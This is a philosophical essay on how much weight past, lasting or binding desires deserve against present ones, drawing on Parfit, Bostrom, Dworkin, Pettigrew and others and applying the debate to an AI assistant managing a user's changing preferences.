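A philosopher who counts past desires can still set aside those that were conditional on their own persistence, where the person wanted something only if she would still want it later. Parfit thinks desires are often conditional in this way when we want something because we expect it to satisfy us, or expect to be distressed without it. Once the desire has gone, we can expect neither. Most tastes are probably like this. Someone who wanted, earlier in the week, to have curry on Friday has no complaint if she wants soup when Friday comes and gets it.

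Other desires are not conditional on the person still having them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows he will never see her again and that his concern will fade. He wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then. The clearest cases are desires about what happens after one's death, because someone who expects no afterlife cannot make such a desire conditional on still having it.

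Ideals usually aren't conditional on the person continuing to hold them. Someone who thinks Venice ought to be saved is unlikely to add that it should be saved only if she goes on thinking so. In this respect, past ideals are harder to dismiss than past tastes. But Parfit gives a different reason for ignoring many of them. If someone loses a desire because she has changed her view of what is worth wanting, she can rationally ignore it, since it depended on a judgment she now rejects.

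Parfit develops the point with an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values risk and strong emotions, and expects that in twenty years he will value security and status instead. If he had to give equal weight to everything he will ever want, he ought to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his more conservative later self. Parfit thinks anyone who requires this misunderstands what it is to have values. The young man believes that his present values are better justified than the ones he expects to have, so he cannot rationally treat the two as equals. When he is middle-aged, he can ignore his youthful values on the same grounds.

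People who see their change of mind as a corruption are an exception. Parfit mentions poets who make worse and worse selections from their own work in successive editions. Someone who thinks her judgment has declined should give more weight to what she used to value. Parfit adds that she still believes what she used to believe, even if she cares about it less. Her present beliefs therefore give her old ideal some support.

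This leaves unconditional desires that the person lost without deciding they were mistaken. The man absorbed by a new passion need not think Venice any less worth saving. His old desires about it are harder to dismiss than a passing taste or an ideal he has rejected. I think desires like these are the best candidates for past desires that still count.

Ignoring a person's rejected ideals may also be harder to justify for an assistant than for the person herself. Parfit's argument is about what someone can rationally do given her own beliefs. She would be close to contradicting herself if she gave equal standing to values she thinks worthless. But an assistant acting for her could give them some weight without contradicting itself, because it need not share her past or present values. If it should ignore them, the reason must be a different one, that it ought to defer to her present judgment.

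### Choosing which past desires to count

Preference utilitarians judge an act by how well it satisfies people's preferences. They could count past preferences always, only sometimes or never, and Rønnow-Rasmussen finds a problem with each option.

A utilitarian who wants to exclude all past desires needs a theory of value that justifies doing so. On one possible theory, satisfying a preference is valuable only for the pleasure of experiencing its satisfaction. But Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will know that they are, and on this theory his wish would count only if it brought him pleasure. The theory also does not easily explain why pleasure from other sources should not be valuable too, and a utilitarian who accepts that it is valuable is no longer a pure preference utilitarian.

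The second option is to count every preference in proportion to its strength, regardless of when the person held it. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now has some interest in selling. Because her earlier preference was stronger, this rule favours keeping the house. Other considerations aside, she would then feel frustrated in a present wish for the sake of one she no longer has, which Rønnow-Rasmussen finds counterintuitive. He also considers a choice between a world of living beings whose preferences for pleasant experiences are satisfied and a world with nobody alive, which contains only the things its dead inhabitants had wanted. If the preferences of the dead were strong enough, the rule would favour the world with nobody alive.

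The remaining option is to count some past preferences and not others. Excluding those that people wanted satisfied only if they still held them leaves the unconditional ones. A utilitarian could instead count a past preference only if satisfying it would frustrate no present one. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this rule because it conflicts with a principle he takes from G. E. Moore, that a thing's intrinsic value depends on its own nature and cannot vary with what it competes against. Many people would probably rather give up the principle than the rule. Under the rule, Tom should sell, and old wishes still matter a little when nothing else is at stake. But it also seems to imply that two years in Japan were good for Gary, who had no present desire against going.

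Krister Bykvist argued in 2003 that utilitarians can solve the problem without excluding preferences merely because they are past. He also noted that the problem arises for anyone who thinks a good life consists partly in achieving one's lifetime ambitions, since they must decide what to do about abandoned ones. A solution that doesn't rely on a preference's date has to identify the troublesome preferences by some other feature, and it must treat present and future preferences with that feature the same way. Conditionality would qualify, since future wishes can lapse just as past ones did. But it would not help with Tom's sister if she had wanted the family to keep the house regardless of what she later preferred.

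H. E. Baber accepts that unconditional past desires count. She is drawn to desire theories because they allow things to harm or benefit people without affecting their experience. A person can therefore be better off for getting what she wanted even if it leaves her unsatisfied. L. W. Sumner objects that desires are about the future, which leaves a gap between wanting something and getting it. Baber does not think this gap defeats the theory, but she has to accept that a person can benefit from something she has stopped caring about.

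*Past Desires and Well-being* (Oxford Podcasts, 2013), a talk at a conference on happiness and well-being, tries to show that desire theorists must reject Baber's view, which is a much stronger claim than that the view is unattractive. They would have to reject it if they accepted the resonance constraint and thought that the benefit must come in the present, when the person no longer has the desire. But the time-of-desire view puts the benefit in the past, when she did have it. To rule that out as well, they would need something like the principle about necessary conditions, and Bruckner's argument about intervals gives them some reason to doubt that principle. The case of Tom's sister shows that Baber's view can have unwelcome results, but a desire theorist can accept those without contradiction.

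### What the assistant would need to record

Each of the woman's choices to study was only about the evening on which she made it, so those choices leave nothing for the assistant to satisfy in month 25. The only desire in the record that can still count is her wish to be a doctor. Someone who counts past desires therefore need not want the assistant to give all 24 months equal weight and plan an evening of study for month 25.

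The assistant would first need to know whether she has actually lost the desire. Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests that people who seem to have dropped a desire may still have it in a weaker form. In that case it is a present desire and should count as one. If the desire is gone, the assistant needs to know whether it was conditional and how she lost it.

| What she wanted at the time | How she lost the wish | Does it still count? |
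|---|---|---|
| To be a doctor if she still wanted to be one | In any way | No |
| To be a doctor whatever she later wanted | She decided that medicine was not worth doing | She can rationally ignore it, on Parfit's argument |
| To be a doctor whatever she later wanted | The band absorbed her, but she still thinks medicine worthwhile | Yes, if any past desire does |
| To be a doctor whatever she later wanted | She thinks her judgment has got worse | Yes, and she may still partly endorse it |

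A log of evenings contains none of this. When she made the remark, the assistant could have asked her what Parfit asks himself about Venice, whether she would want this even if she later stopped wanting it. It would also have helped to ask why she wanted to be a doctor. If she liked the idea of the work and the salary, the wish was probably closer to a taste, and conditional. If she thought treating the sick was one of the best things a person could do, it was an ideal. These questions are much harder to answer after the change, when she may describe her old wish in a way that suits her new life. But only she can say later whether she decided against medicine or just drifted away from it.

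Even if the wish was unconditional, she still thinks medicine worthwhile, and the assistant is supposed to improve her whole life, it still needs to know how strongly she wanted to be a doctor. Band practice scores about 1.39 higher than study for the free evening. If one evening of study would raise her chance of becoming a doctor by one in a thousand, the assistant should plan study only if satisfying the old wish is worth more than 1,390 on the same scale. A serious ambition might be worth that much and a passing thought would not be, but the assistant can't tell from one remark which hers was.

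## The view that longer-held and steadier desires count for more

A serious ambition is usually stronger than a passing thought and lasts longer. Someone who wanted to be a doctor for ten years seems to have more at stake than someone who wanted it equally badly for an afternoon. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a desire's weight is proportional to how long a person has it, other things being equal. He assumes for the sake of argument that satisfying desires is good.

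Jeremy Bentham thought much the same about pleasure, holding that a pleasure that lasts twice as long is twice as good because it contains twice as much pleasant experience. Desires need a separate argument, because satisfying one need not involve any experience. But duration already figures in a standard desire theory, which Skow (2009) sets out in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*. On this theory, the value of an episode of satisfaction is the intensity of the desire times the length of the episode. An episode is a stretch of time during which someone wants something that is in fact the case. Like Bruckner, Skow counts a desire about the future as already satisfied if its object will come about, though he notes that some desire theorists would make an exception for desires that lapse before that happens.

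### The Wall

Bostrom's main case concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who come into existence as adults, live for two hours and then die. Long afterwards, somebody must paint a wall a single colour. Alice wanted it yellow for both hours. Bob wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. The three desires are equally strong and equally well informed, and nobody else has a preference about the colour. A concurrentist would say that the colour benefits neither of them, because neither is alive to want it. Bostrom asks what the painter should do if their desires count anyway.

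If duration made no difference, the three colours would be equally good, since each satisfies one desire and frustrates two. Bostrom objects that this treats Alice unfairly. Yellow gives her everything she wanted, while blue or green gives Bob half of what he wanted and Alice nothing. To call these results equally good is to value Bob's half-satisfaction as much as Alice's complete satisfaction, although Alice and Bob are equals in every relevant way.

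If every satisfied desire counted equally, blue would be as good for Bob as yellow is for Alice. But if Bob could somehow have both his wishes, he would gain twice as much as Alice ever could, merely because he changed his mind. Bostrom does not want to reward fickleness in this way. The result would also depend on how finely we divide desires. Suppose Bob's favourite colour drifts smoothly from blue to green, and he tolerates nearby shades. In a sense he then has infinitely many desires, and any shade in between satisfies infinitely many of them, so blue-green would outweigh yellow even if there were a thousand people like Alice.

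If an assistant stored every small adjustment of taste as a new preference and counted each one equally, it would give the most weight to the periods when a person was least settled. Weighting preferences by how long they last avoids this, because two hours of drifting count as only two hours. This is probably the paper's most useful argument for anyone designing an assistant.

### From equal persons to equal moments

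To say how much duration matters, Bostrom divides each life into very short stretches, which he calls point-individuals. For definiteness he makes them a minute long. He then strengthens the principle that equal persons count equally into the principle that equal moments of persons count equally. The value that a state of affairs P has through satisfying desires is then

DSV(P) = Σ R(Pᵢ)

where the sum runs over every moment i of every person, and R(Pᵢ) is the weight of the desire for P at that moment. R depends on the desire's strength and perhaps on other things, such as how well informed it is. If each minute of wanting has a weight of 1, yellow gets 120, and blue and green get 60 each. Adding Clare, whose wishes match Bob's throughout, produces a three-way tie at 120. With a third person like Bob, blue and green rise to 180 each (the paper prints 160, an arithmetical slip), and the painter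 should choose one of them.

The step from persons to moments needs more defence than Bostrom gives it. He imagines Alice living for two hours beside 120 people who live one after another for a minute each, all wanting a wall painted different colours. His formula gives her desire 120 times the weight of any of theirs. But painting the wall in the first person's colour would satisfy him completely, just as yellow would satisfy Alice completely. The two results therefore look equally good by the standard used in the argument about Bob, which depended on comparing complete satisfaction with half-satisfaction. Bostrom answers that Alice has a greater quantity of desire, much as someone who lives longer needs more bread. That is reasonable, but he assumes that the good of satisfying a desire builds up day by day as the need for bread does.

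He mentions in a note that one could instead divide a desire's weight by the length of the person's life. This choice doesn't matter for an assistant with only one user, because dividing the weights of her old and new desires by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

Another result matters more when only one person's desires are involved. If Alice had never existed, the painter would count 60 for blue and 60 for green. The formula would not favour green, the colour Bob wanted last, though many people would choose it without hesitation.

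### The argument from relativity

Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to give weight only to a person's most recent desire, and one of his reasons comes from physics. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, and none of them is wrong. Suppose Alice is on a distant planet and changes her mind at about the time you decide what to do for her. Whether she has changed it yet depends on how fast you are moving relative to her. If only her most recent desire counted, you could escape an obligation by getting into a fast spaceship. Bostrom rejects rules that count only present and future desires, or only past and present ones, for the same reason.

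It is hard to deny that value should be the same for all observers, whatever their speed. Wilkinson relies on the same assumption in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*. He objects that if theories for comparing infinite worlds take account of when valuable events occur, observers at different speeds would use them to reach opposite verdicts. He repairs the theories by using quantities on which all observers agree, rather than concluding that times must be irrelevant.

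Someone who favours recent desires can do the same. Observers disagree about the order of two events only when light could not have travelled from either to the other. This never happens with a person's desires, because she is there for all of them, so every observer agrees that Bob wanted blue before he wanted green. They also agree on how much time passed in between on a watch Bob was wearing, which physicists call proper time, so a rule could discount his desires gradually by age without depending on anyone's speed.

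Bostrom concedes part of this in a note, saying that his argument does not straightforwardly rule out theories of individual decision-making that treat a person's past and future desires differently, since the person herself provides a natural frame of reference. He thinks the problem arises when someone has to add up the changing desires of people who are moving relative to one another.

Bob's own timeline puts his desires in order, but it doesn't settle how far along it he is when a distant painter picks up her brush. A defender could count the last desire from which a light signal could have reached the painter before she acted. Observers moving at any speed would agree on which desire that is, and the rule can be applied to each person separately. The answer would depend on where the painter is, but so does what she can find out about Bob. The question hardly comes up in the original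 case, because she paints the wall long after Bob's death. It matters just as little to an assistant, which can act only on records that have reached it. Light would take only about a fifteenth of a second to reach its server from the other side of the world, roughly 20,000 kilometres away.

The argument therefore seems to fail against a carefully stated preference for recent desires, but this does not show that the preference is justified. Someone who wants to give Bob's second hour priority over his first still has to explain why the order matters.

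### Simbad's burial

Bostrom himself says the reasons for following later wishes are practical. In his example, Simbad the sailor had always wanted to be buried at sea, but in the last week of his life, while fully competent, he decided he would rather lie in the churchyard beside his wife and relatives. Proportional weighting seems to favour the sea by an enormous margin.

There are several ways to resist this conclusion. Simbad may have wanted a fitting end to his life all along and realised only at the end that he had been a husband and father more than a sailor. In that case the churchyard satisfies his lifelong desire as well as the recent one. Or his later wish may have been better informed, which could give it more weight per minute. The person arranging the funeral may also be responsible only for carrying out Simbad's last wishes, not for working out what would satisfy most of his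 desires. Finally, most people want to be free to change their minds for as long as they are competent, and overriding Simbad would set a bad precedent. This last reason fits well with Bostrom's theory, since people presumably want that freedom for most of their lives.

If none of these reasons applied, Bostrom would bury Simbad at sea. He suspects that any remaining discomfort arises because we can't imagine a case so unlike real ones. He may be right, but the stipulations remove nearly everything that makes a change of mind worth respecting. People who still favour the churchyard may think that Simbad had the authority to decide, no matter how long he had wanted something else.

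The theory also favours later desires in a less obvious way. People usually care about their own future, so at thirty a woman may want her desires at fifty to be satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. Satisfying those later desires also satisfies the one she had at thirty. Over a long life, a person forms many such wishes for her later self. If people care more about their future than their past, it is therefore better, other things being equal, to satisfy late desires than early ones. Bostrom infers that extending an existing life is better than creating a new person who would live equally well for the same number of years. The effect has a limit if people discount their future welfare exponentially, because wishes from the distant past then add almost nothing. He thinks that at a discount rate of a few per cent a year, the extra weight would level off after roughly a normal lifespan.

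### Sleep and desires out of mind

Bostrom measures how long a desire has been held in subjective time, by which he means how much experience has taken place, regardless of how long it felt. A human mind running on a computer at a thousand times the speed of a brain would have a thousand times as many moments of experience in an hour. He rejects calendar time because it would let a person strengthen a claim by sleeping. He imagines someone who wants to be made king and falls into a dreamless sleep for many millennia. It would be absurd if he woke up with a claim that outweighed everyone else's objections.

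It is doubtful whether anyone can make this idea precise. Mogensen (2023) argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that we know of no account of subjective duration on which it plausibly determines how good or bad pleasant and unpleasant sensations are. Subjective duration may be no easier to defend as a measure for desires. The problem makes little difference in ordinary cases, because people are awake for about as many hours in one month as in the next.

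A more serious difficulty concerns desires that a person has but isn't thinking about. On Bostrom's measure, they count for nothing during dreamless sleep. If they counted whenever the person was conscious of anything, a sleeping man's wish to visit the moon would count while he dreamed about chess and stop counting when the dream ended. Bostrom finds this implausible and is inclined to count only desires that are in mind. He thinks this leaves more than one might expect, since killing someone who has never thought about staying alive would still frustrate plans he has thought about, such as a ski trip. But Bostrom admits that people may be tempted to extend his reasoning and conclude that only experiences matter.

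Counting only the time a desire is conscious removes much of the appeal of weighting desires by duration. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, points out that people want to keep their jobs even though they rarely notice this desire until their jobs are at risk. Someone who forgets to pay off a credit card still wants to pay it off. The commitments that last longest are often ones people seldom think about, so under this restriction a month's infatuation could outweigh a long and contented marriage.

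### Steadiness

Mariqueo-Russell starts from a problem for what he calls simple concurrentism, the view that how much a person benefits from a fulfilled desire depends on how strong the desire is at the moment of fulfilment. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more intensely than a novelist wants to finish her book. Simple concurrentism implies that shouting benefits the driver more than finishing benefits the novelist. It also implies that the novelist loses much of the benefit if her desire weakens just before she writes the last line.

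A concurrentist could say that the driver's desire only feels strong. Mariqueo-Russell agrees that a desire's felt strength can differ from its actual strength, but he thinks this only makes the problem less frequent. He also doesn't accept Heathwood's suggestion that we treat a changing desire as a series of momentary ones. If each moment lasts a second, someone who wants to play a ninety-minute football match gets 5,400 satisfactions from playing it, while a climber who wants to reach a summit gets one. Bostrom's sum also divides desires into moments, but it avoids this particular result because it counts how long the climber wanted to reach the summit, not how long she spent reaching it.

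Mariqueo-Russell proposes that the benefit depends on a desire's average strength over its lifetime, magnified by how long the person has it. He suggests multiplying the two, with each further unit of time adding less than the one before:

b = s̄ · g(T)

Here s̄ is the average strength, T is the length of time, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. He allows that g might eventually stop rising, so a weak desire could not outweigh a much stronger one just by lasting for decades. If g(T) were T, b would be average strength times length, which is the same as adding up the strengths moment by moment. Bostrom's formula, with strength as the only other factor, is therefore the special case in which, at a given average strength, each extra moment counts as much as the last.

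The theory deals well with a sudden loss of enthusiasm. Suppose the botanist who campaigned for her valley cared about it at strength 8 for forty years and at strength 0.1 for the last two days. Her average is still 8.00 to two decimal places, so the government's decision benefits her almost as much as if her enthusiasm had never weakened. The theory has more difficulty if she stops caring completely. Mariqueo-Russell takes no position on whether a desire must still exist when its object comes about. The botanist gets nearly the full benefit if it need not, but nothing if it must, as in the version he calls stability-adjusted concurrentism. On that version, a drop in strength from 0.1 to zero removes almost the entire benefit despite her forty years of caring, which is at least as hard to believe as what the simple view implies.

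Averaging also ignores whether a desire is growing or fading. Suppose one desire grows steadily from strength 1 to strength 3 before it is fulfilled, while another fades from 3 to 1 over the same period. Both average 2, so fulfilling either gives the same benefit, though many people would expect satisfying the growing desire to do more good. Mariqueo-Russell replies that satisfying a growing desire often feels better, and since people generally want to feel satisfied, it often satisfies an additional desire. This explains part of the intuition. But the fading desire may be about to disappear, and an assistant that used only the average would ignore that.

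Another objection is that the theory seems to reward delay. If satisfying a desire is better the longer one has held it, a person who wants to go for a run sometime today should wait until the evening. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for desires that leave the time open, and thinks it quite plausible for an ambition such as climbing Everest before dying. When someone wants a thing immediately, as a thirsty person wants water, waiting also frustrates the desire, and he thinks this cancels the gain. An assistant following the theory would still have some reason to postpone errands its user was happy to have done at any time.

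Mariqueo-Russell gives weight to how long and how steadily a desire is held, partly because people tend to identify with their lasting desires. But a man may crave cigarettes for thirty years and wish throughout that he didn't. Jason Raibley's rival theory ties a person's good mainly to the values she stably identifies with, so it can exclude such a craving. Mariqueo-Russell finds that theory too complicated and replies that real addictions usually frustrate more and stronger desires than they satisfy. Even so, an assistant that measured only how long the man had bought cigarettes would badly misjudge what mattered to him.

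### The log by duration

The woman's evening choices leave nothing to satisfy in month 25, so applying this view requires a single thing, like the painter's wall, about which her desires changed between the two periods. Suppose the assistant also manages her savings. In months 1–18 she wanted to spend them on a course of study, and since month 19 she has wanted, equally strongly, to spend them on equipment for the band. Neither wish depended on her continuing to have it. She can afford only one, and the assistant must place the order in month 25.

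Counting the months so far, study leads by 18 to 6, so the new desire would have to be three times as strong as the old one to tie. At equal strength, they would tie after twelve more months of wanting the equipment, at the end of month 36. Under Mariqueo-Russell's theory, the lead depends on how quickly extra time loses its value. If g is the square root, for illustration, study leads by about 4.2 to 2.4, and the new desire needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong to tie. Desires of equal strength would still tie at the end of month 36. If time stopped counting after twelve months instead, they would tie at the end of month 30. On stability-adjusted concurrentism, the old wish has no weight once she has lost it, so the assistant should buy the equipment.

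The log leaves out two facts about her that could change the totals. One is how often she had each desire in mind. If only conscious desires count, and she thinks about the equipment three times as often as she used to think about the course, the totals are equal. The other is whether she also wanted her later self to get whatever she would then want. If she had that wish for all 24 months, at half the strength of the other two desires, it adds 12 to the band's total and again produces a tie.

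Even without these complications, the count of 18 months to 6 is incomplete. Bostrom's sum includes future moments as well as past ones, and he rejects rules that leave future moments out. If the woman will go on wanting the equipment for more than twelve more months, the assistant should buy it now, even though she has wanted the course for longer so far. If she will lose interest in the spring and want neither, it should pay for the course. If she goes back to wanting the course, each month of that would also count toward it.

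The assistant therefore has to forecast how long the new desire will last. Suppose that, from month 25, it has the same chance of ending at the close of every month. Its expected remaining length is then one month divided by that chance, so the equipment is the better purchase if the chance is below one in twelve. Six months of records are not enough to tell whether it is. A desire with a one-in-twelve chance of ending each month would last six months about 59 per cent of the time, and one with a one-in-four chance about 18 per cent of the time. The only earlier preference in the log, wanting to study, lasted at least eighteen months. If that suggests her preferences tend to last, it is evidence for buying the band equipment.

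## The view that an earlier self may bind a later one

The rules so far either weigh an old desire or ignore it, but sometimes a person says something in order to overrule what she will say later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

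If the assistant always follows Alice's latest request, her earlier instruction can never have any effect, because it was meant for occasions when she would ask for something else. If the assistant always follows the instruction, she can never change her mind about food. An assistant that judged everything by her initial reward function would have the same fault. Comparing how strongly or how long she has wanted each thing doesn't help much, because Alice was claiming authority over a later decision, which is different from having a strong desire about it.

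### Ulysses and the five-minute app

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. In a Ulysses contract, someone similarly asks others to hold her to a decision against her later wishes. For example, a person with a recurrent mental illness may ask her doctors to treat her during the next episode even if she refuses.

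Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes an everyday case. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media. He would rather stay off it than spend thirty minutes there, but he knows that once he logs on he will want the thirty. Afterwards he will again think that five minutes would have been best. If he has no way to stop himself after five minutes, he should not log on, which gives him his second choice. If he first installs an app that cuts him off after five minutes, he gets his first choice, less whatever the app costs him.

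Binding seems reasonable here because the man holds the same view when he installs the app and when he looks back on the afternoon. Alice may be in the same position. If she craves a burger at seven but would regret eating it by nine, a refusal serves the preference she holds nearly all the time. But perhaps her health has recovered, or she has decided that a slightly longer life isn't worth giving up the food she enjoys. In that case, she may never be glad of the refusal.

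Some decision theorists defend resolute choice, the theory that a rational person adopts whatever plan best suits her preferences at the time and then follows it exactly, even if her preferences change. Pettigrew objects that once a plan covering her whole life was available, she could never rationally act on a new preference.

Another approach holds that a tempted person's values stay the same. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still values facing death without religion, and that fear is disrupting the usual link between his values and his actions. Bill should not call the priest, because that would conflict with what he values now. Brenda, also an atheist, converts during a trip to the Vatican after returning each day to stand before Michelangelo's *Pietà*. On the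 way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values really have changed, so it is fine for her to have one.

If Alice is like Bill, an assistant can refuse her request because of her present values, without giving her past self any authority. The danger is that anyone who wants to keep an old instruction in force can describe every change of mind as a lapse.

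### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman involves a change of ideals, not a lapse. The young man, whom Pettigrew calls Pyotr, is a socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it, and arranges that only his wife, Anna, can revoke it. Because he fears he will lose his ideals as he gets older, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. He later loses his ideals and asks her to do so. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse.

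This is puzzling, because people can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit's explanation is that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young man to whom Anna made the promise. He therefore cannot release her from it, just as Pettigrew could not release his father from a promise to his mother. The young man had taken the same view of himself, telling his wife that his ideals were essential to him and that if he lost them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

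However, the explanation also weakens the young man's position. If the older Pyotr is a different person, the young man gave away land that he had never owned and that someone else would inherit. Parfit (1973) himself argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that past commitments are less binding when the earlier and later selves are only weakly connected. Anna may still owe it to the young man to keep her promise, but it does not follow that the older man owes anyone the land. An assistant also isn't quite in Anna's position, because Alice gave it an instruction, and people can usually withdraw the instructions they give to those who act for them.

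### Dworkin on deciding in advance

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks whether a competent person can rule out life-prolonging treatment for a time when she has dementia, even if she then pleads for it. He defends advance decisions on the assumption that the earlier and later selves are the same person, and accepts that he would have to abandon many of his arguments if a person's identity did not survive dementia.

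Dworkin thinks the authority of an advance decision depends on why we let people make their own decisions. If we do so because they usually know what is best for them, an advance decision has little authority, because people are poor judges of what would be best for them in circumstances they have never encountered. But we also let people smoke when they agree that smoking is bad for them, and we let a patient refuse treatment so that someone else can have it. He concludes that autonomy matters mainly because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Someone who wants her life to have a certain character will care how others treat her at the end of it.

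Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. After an accident, he needs blood and pleads for it. If he is competent at that point, Dworkin would give him the transfusion, even if everyone is confident that he will be appalled by his decision the next day. If the accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so the difference must be that he can countermand his earlier decision only while he is competent.

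This argument supports Alice's later request. Dworkin, a leading defender of advance decisions, lets the earlier decision prevail only after a person has lost the general capacity to direct her life by her own values. Nothing in the example suggests that Alice lacks this capacity when she asks for fast food, and Dworkin counts at least some cases of giving in to temptation as exercises of autonomy. He would therefore probably have the assistant place the order, even if she will regret it in the morning.

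In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagines that she had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and he argues that the directive should govern. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* defends the same conclusion for patients made medically incompetent by dementia. In the 1986 essay, Dworkin called the consequences of his argument austere. He allowed that we may be unable to refuse someone who pleads for her life, or may have good reasons not to, but he insisted that acting on those reasons would violate the patient's autonomy.

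Dworkin's argument also requires the patient to have actually made a decision in the past about the circumstances she is now in. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit the way she used to live, so the argument doesn't apply to the great majority of people with dementia, who never made such a decision. Similarly, if Alice had simply ordered salads for three years, the argument would give an assistant no grounds for refusing her a burger.

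### The person who is there now

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death while the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Margo can clearly still do both. Dresser adds, in a lecture described in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, that people who write directives may not foresee how they would experience dementia. If Margo wrote her directive because she wrongly expected to be miserable, following it would not give her what she wanted.

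Dworkin could answer that some people would refuse such a life even if they would be content in it, because it would be so unlike everything they had cared about. This seems right, but Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, has another argument that applies to them too, based on the moral and legal duties to safeguard the interests of people living with disabilities. Doctors owe those duties to the patient as she is now, whatever she used to think of people in her condition.

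Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, stays closer to Dworkin's theory. Dworkin distinguished a person's interest in pleasant experiences from her "critical interests", which concern what she thinks makes a life good. He thought that people with dementia could no longer form critical interests. Jaworska disputes this, and also questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. According to *Who decides now?* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Justice, she thinks that what matters is the ability to value, or to care about something in a lasting and meaningful way. A person can do this without understanding her life as a whole. For example, a man with Alzheimer's disease might have forgotten most of his career but still want to be useful, and be upset whenever the staff won't let him help. On Jaworska's view, he may well have values that others should respect.

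Dresser and Jaworska would not protect exactly the same patients. Dresser's argument protects someone who enjoys music and sunshine but no longer values anything, while Jaworska's reply to Dworkin does not. Jaworska's view would protect the man who wants to be useful, even if helping the staff tires him and brings him little pleasure. *Advance decisions in dementia* makes the more modest claim that people with dementia have some right to make present choices because doing so gives them a sense of liberty.

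Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, separates what a person believes from what she wants. Dementia can make her beliefs about the consequences of her choices less reliable, but he sees less reason to think it makes her desires less legitimate. At a club for adults with cognitive disabilities that he has helped run for twenty years, carers often help people find ways to reach their goals and are rarely tempted to replace those goals. He suspects that people treat dementia differently because they compare the patient with the person she used to be.

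The distinction also helps in Alice's case. If she asks for fast food because she wrongly thinks her doctor said she can eat what she likes, the assistant can correct the mistake without overruling anything she values.

### A vote for the earlier self

Pettigrew thinks neither self should simply overrule the other. He defends basing the decision on a weighted sum of each self's utilities, the numbers for how much that self values each outcome. He compares a person to a university department whose members take turns as head. The head can give some extra weight to her own projects but has to consider everyone else's.

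Pettigrew's main reason for including past selves is that they may have made sacrifices. He thinks a present self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices is obliged to give some weight to the preferences of the selves who made them, and more weight the greater the sacrifice. Alice, for example, may be healthy now because she spent a year without food she liked. Robert Nozick's well-known objection to such principles is that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. One of Pettigrew's replies is that people can have obligations that it would be wrong to enforce.

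He also imagines a group of kidnapped people, only one of whom can make decisions at a time. Whoever has that power ought to consider the others, even if they have sacrificed nothing for her. This example supports later selves at least as much as earlier ones, since a binding instruction leaves the later self powerless.

The argument from sacrifice is also a poor fit for people who want to bind their later selves. To prevent people from creating obligations through calculated favours, Pettigrew says that giving something up is not a sacrifice if the point is to get something back. Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni to give her the option of going to university, but not if she did it to get her to go. By the same standard, Alice's year of dieting creates an obligation if she wanted to leave her later self healthy and free to choose, but not if she wanted to make her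 later self keep dieting. Pettigrew also later doubted that a vegetarian's years without meat oblige her to keep avoiding it once she has dementia and wants it.

The assistant's decision can depend heavily on the weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose that when Alice gave the instruction, she rated a refusal 4 points better than an order, and that tonight she rates it 6 points worse. If she only has a craving, tomorrow she will rate the refusal 3 points better. If she has changed for good, she will still rate it 6 points worse. The table gives the weighted average of these ratings, and the assistant refuses if the average is positive.

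| Weights on earlier Alice, Alice tonight, Alice tomorrow | If it is a craving | If she has changed for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +0.33, refuse | −2.67, order |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −2.2, order | −4.0, order |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | +1.9, refuse | +1.0, refuse |

If Alice has changed permanently, the assistant should refuse only if her earlier self has a weight above 0.6. Pettigrew thinks it is often reasonable for a person to give extra weight to her current self and to selves with similar values. Tonight, Alice might choose weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. When she gave the instruction, she might have chosen 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. She can follow Pettigrew's advice on both occasions and reach opposite conclusions. He can accept this, because his theory is about what a person should do at the time she decides. But an assistant that has instructions from both occasions still needs a way to choose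 between the two sets of weights.

Pettigrew's own example of binding covers only the earlier occasion. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he expects that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit it, because his retired self's values differ so much from his present ones that they deserve less weight. The more the two sets of values differ, the less weight the later ones get. Pettigrew regards this as an advantage, since Fernando need not give in just because his later self will feel very strongly.

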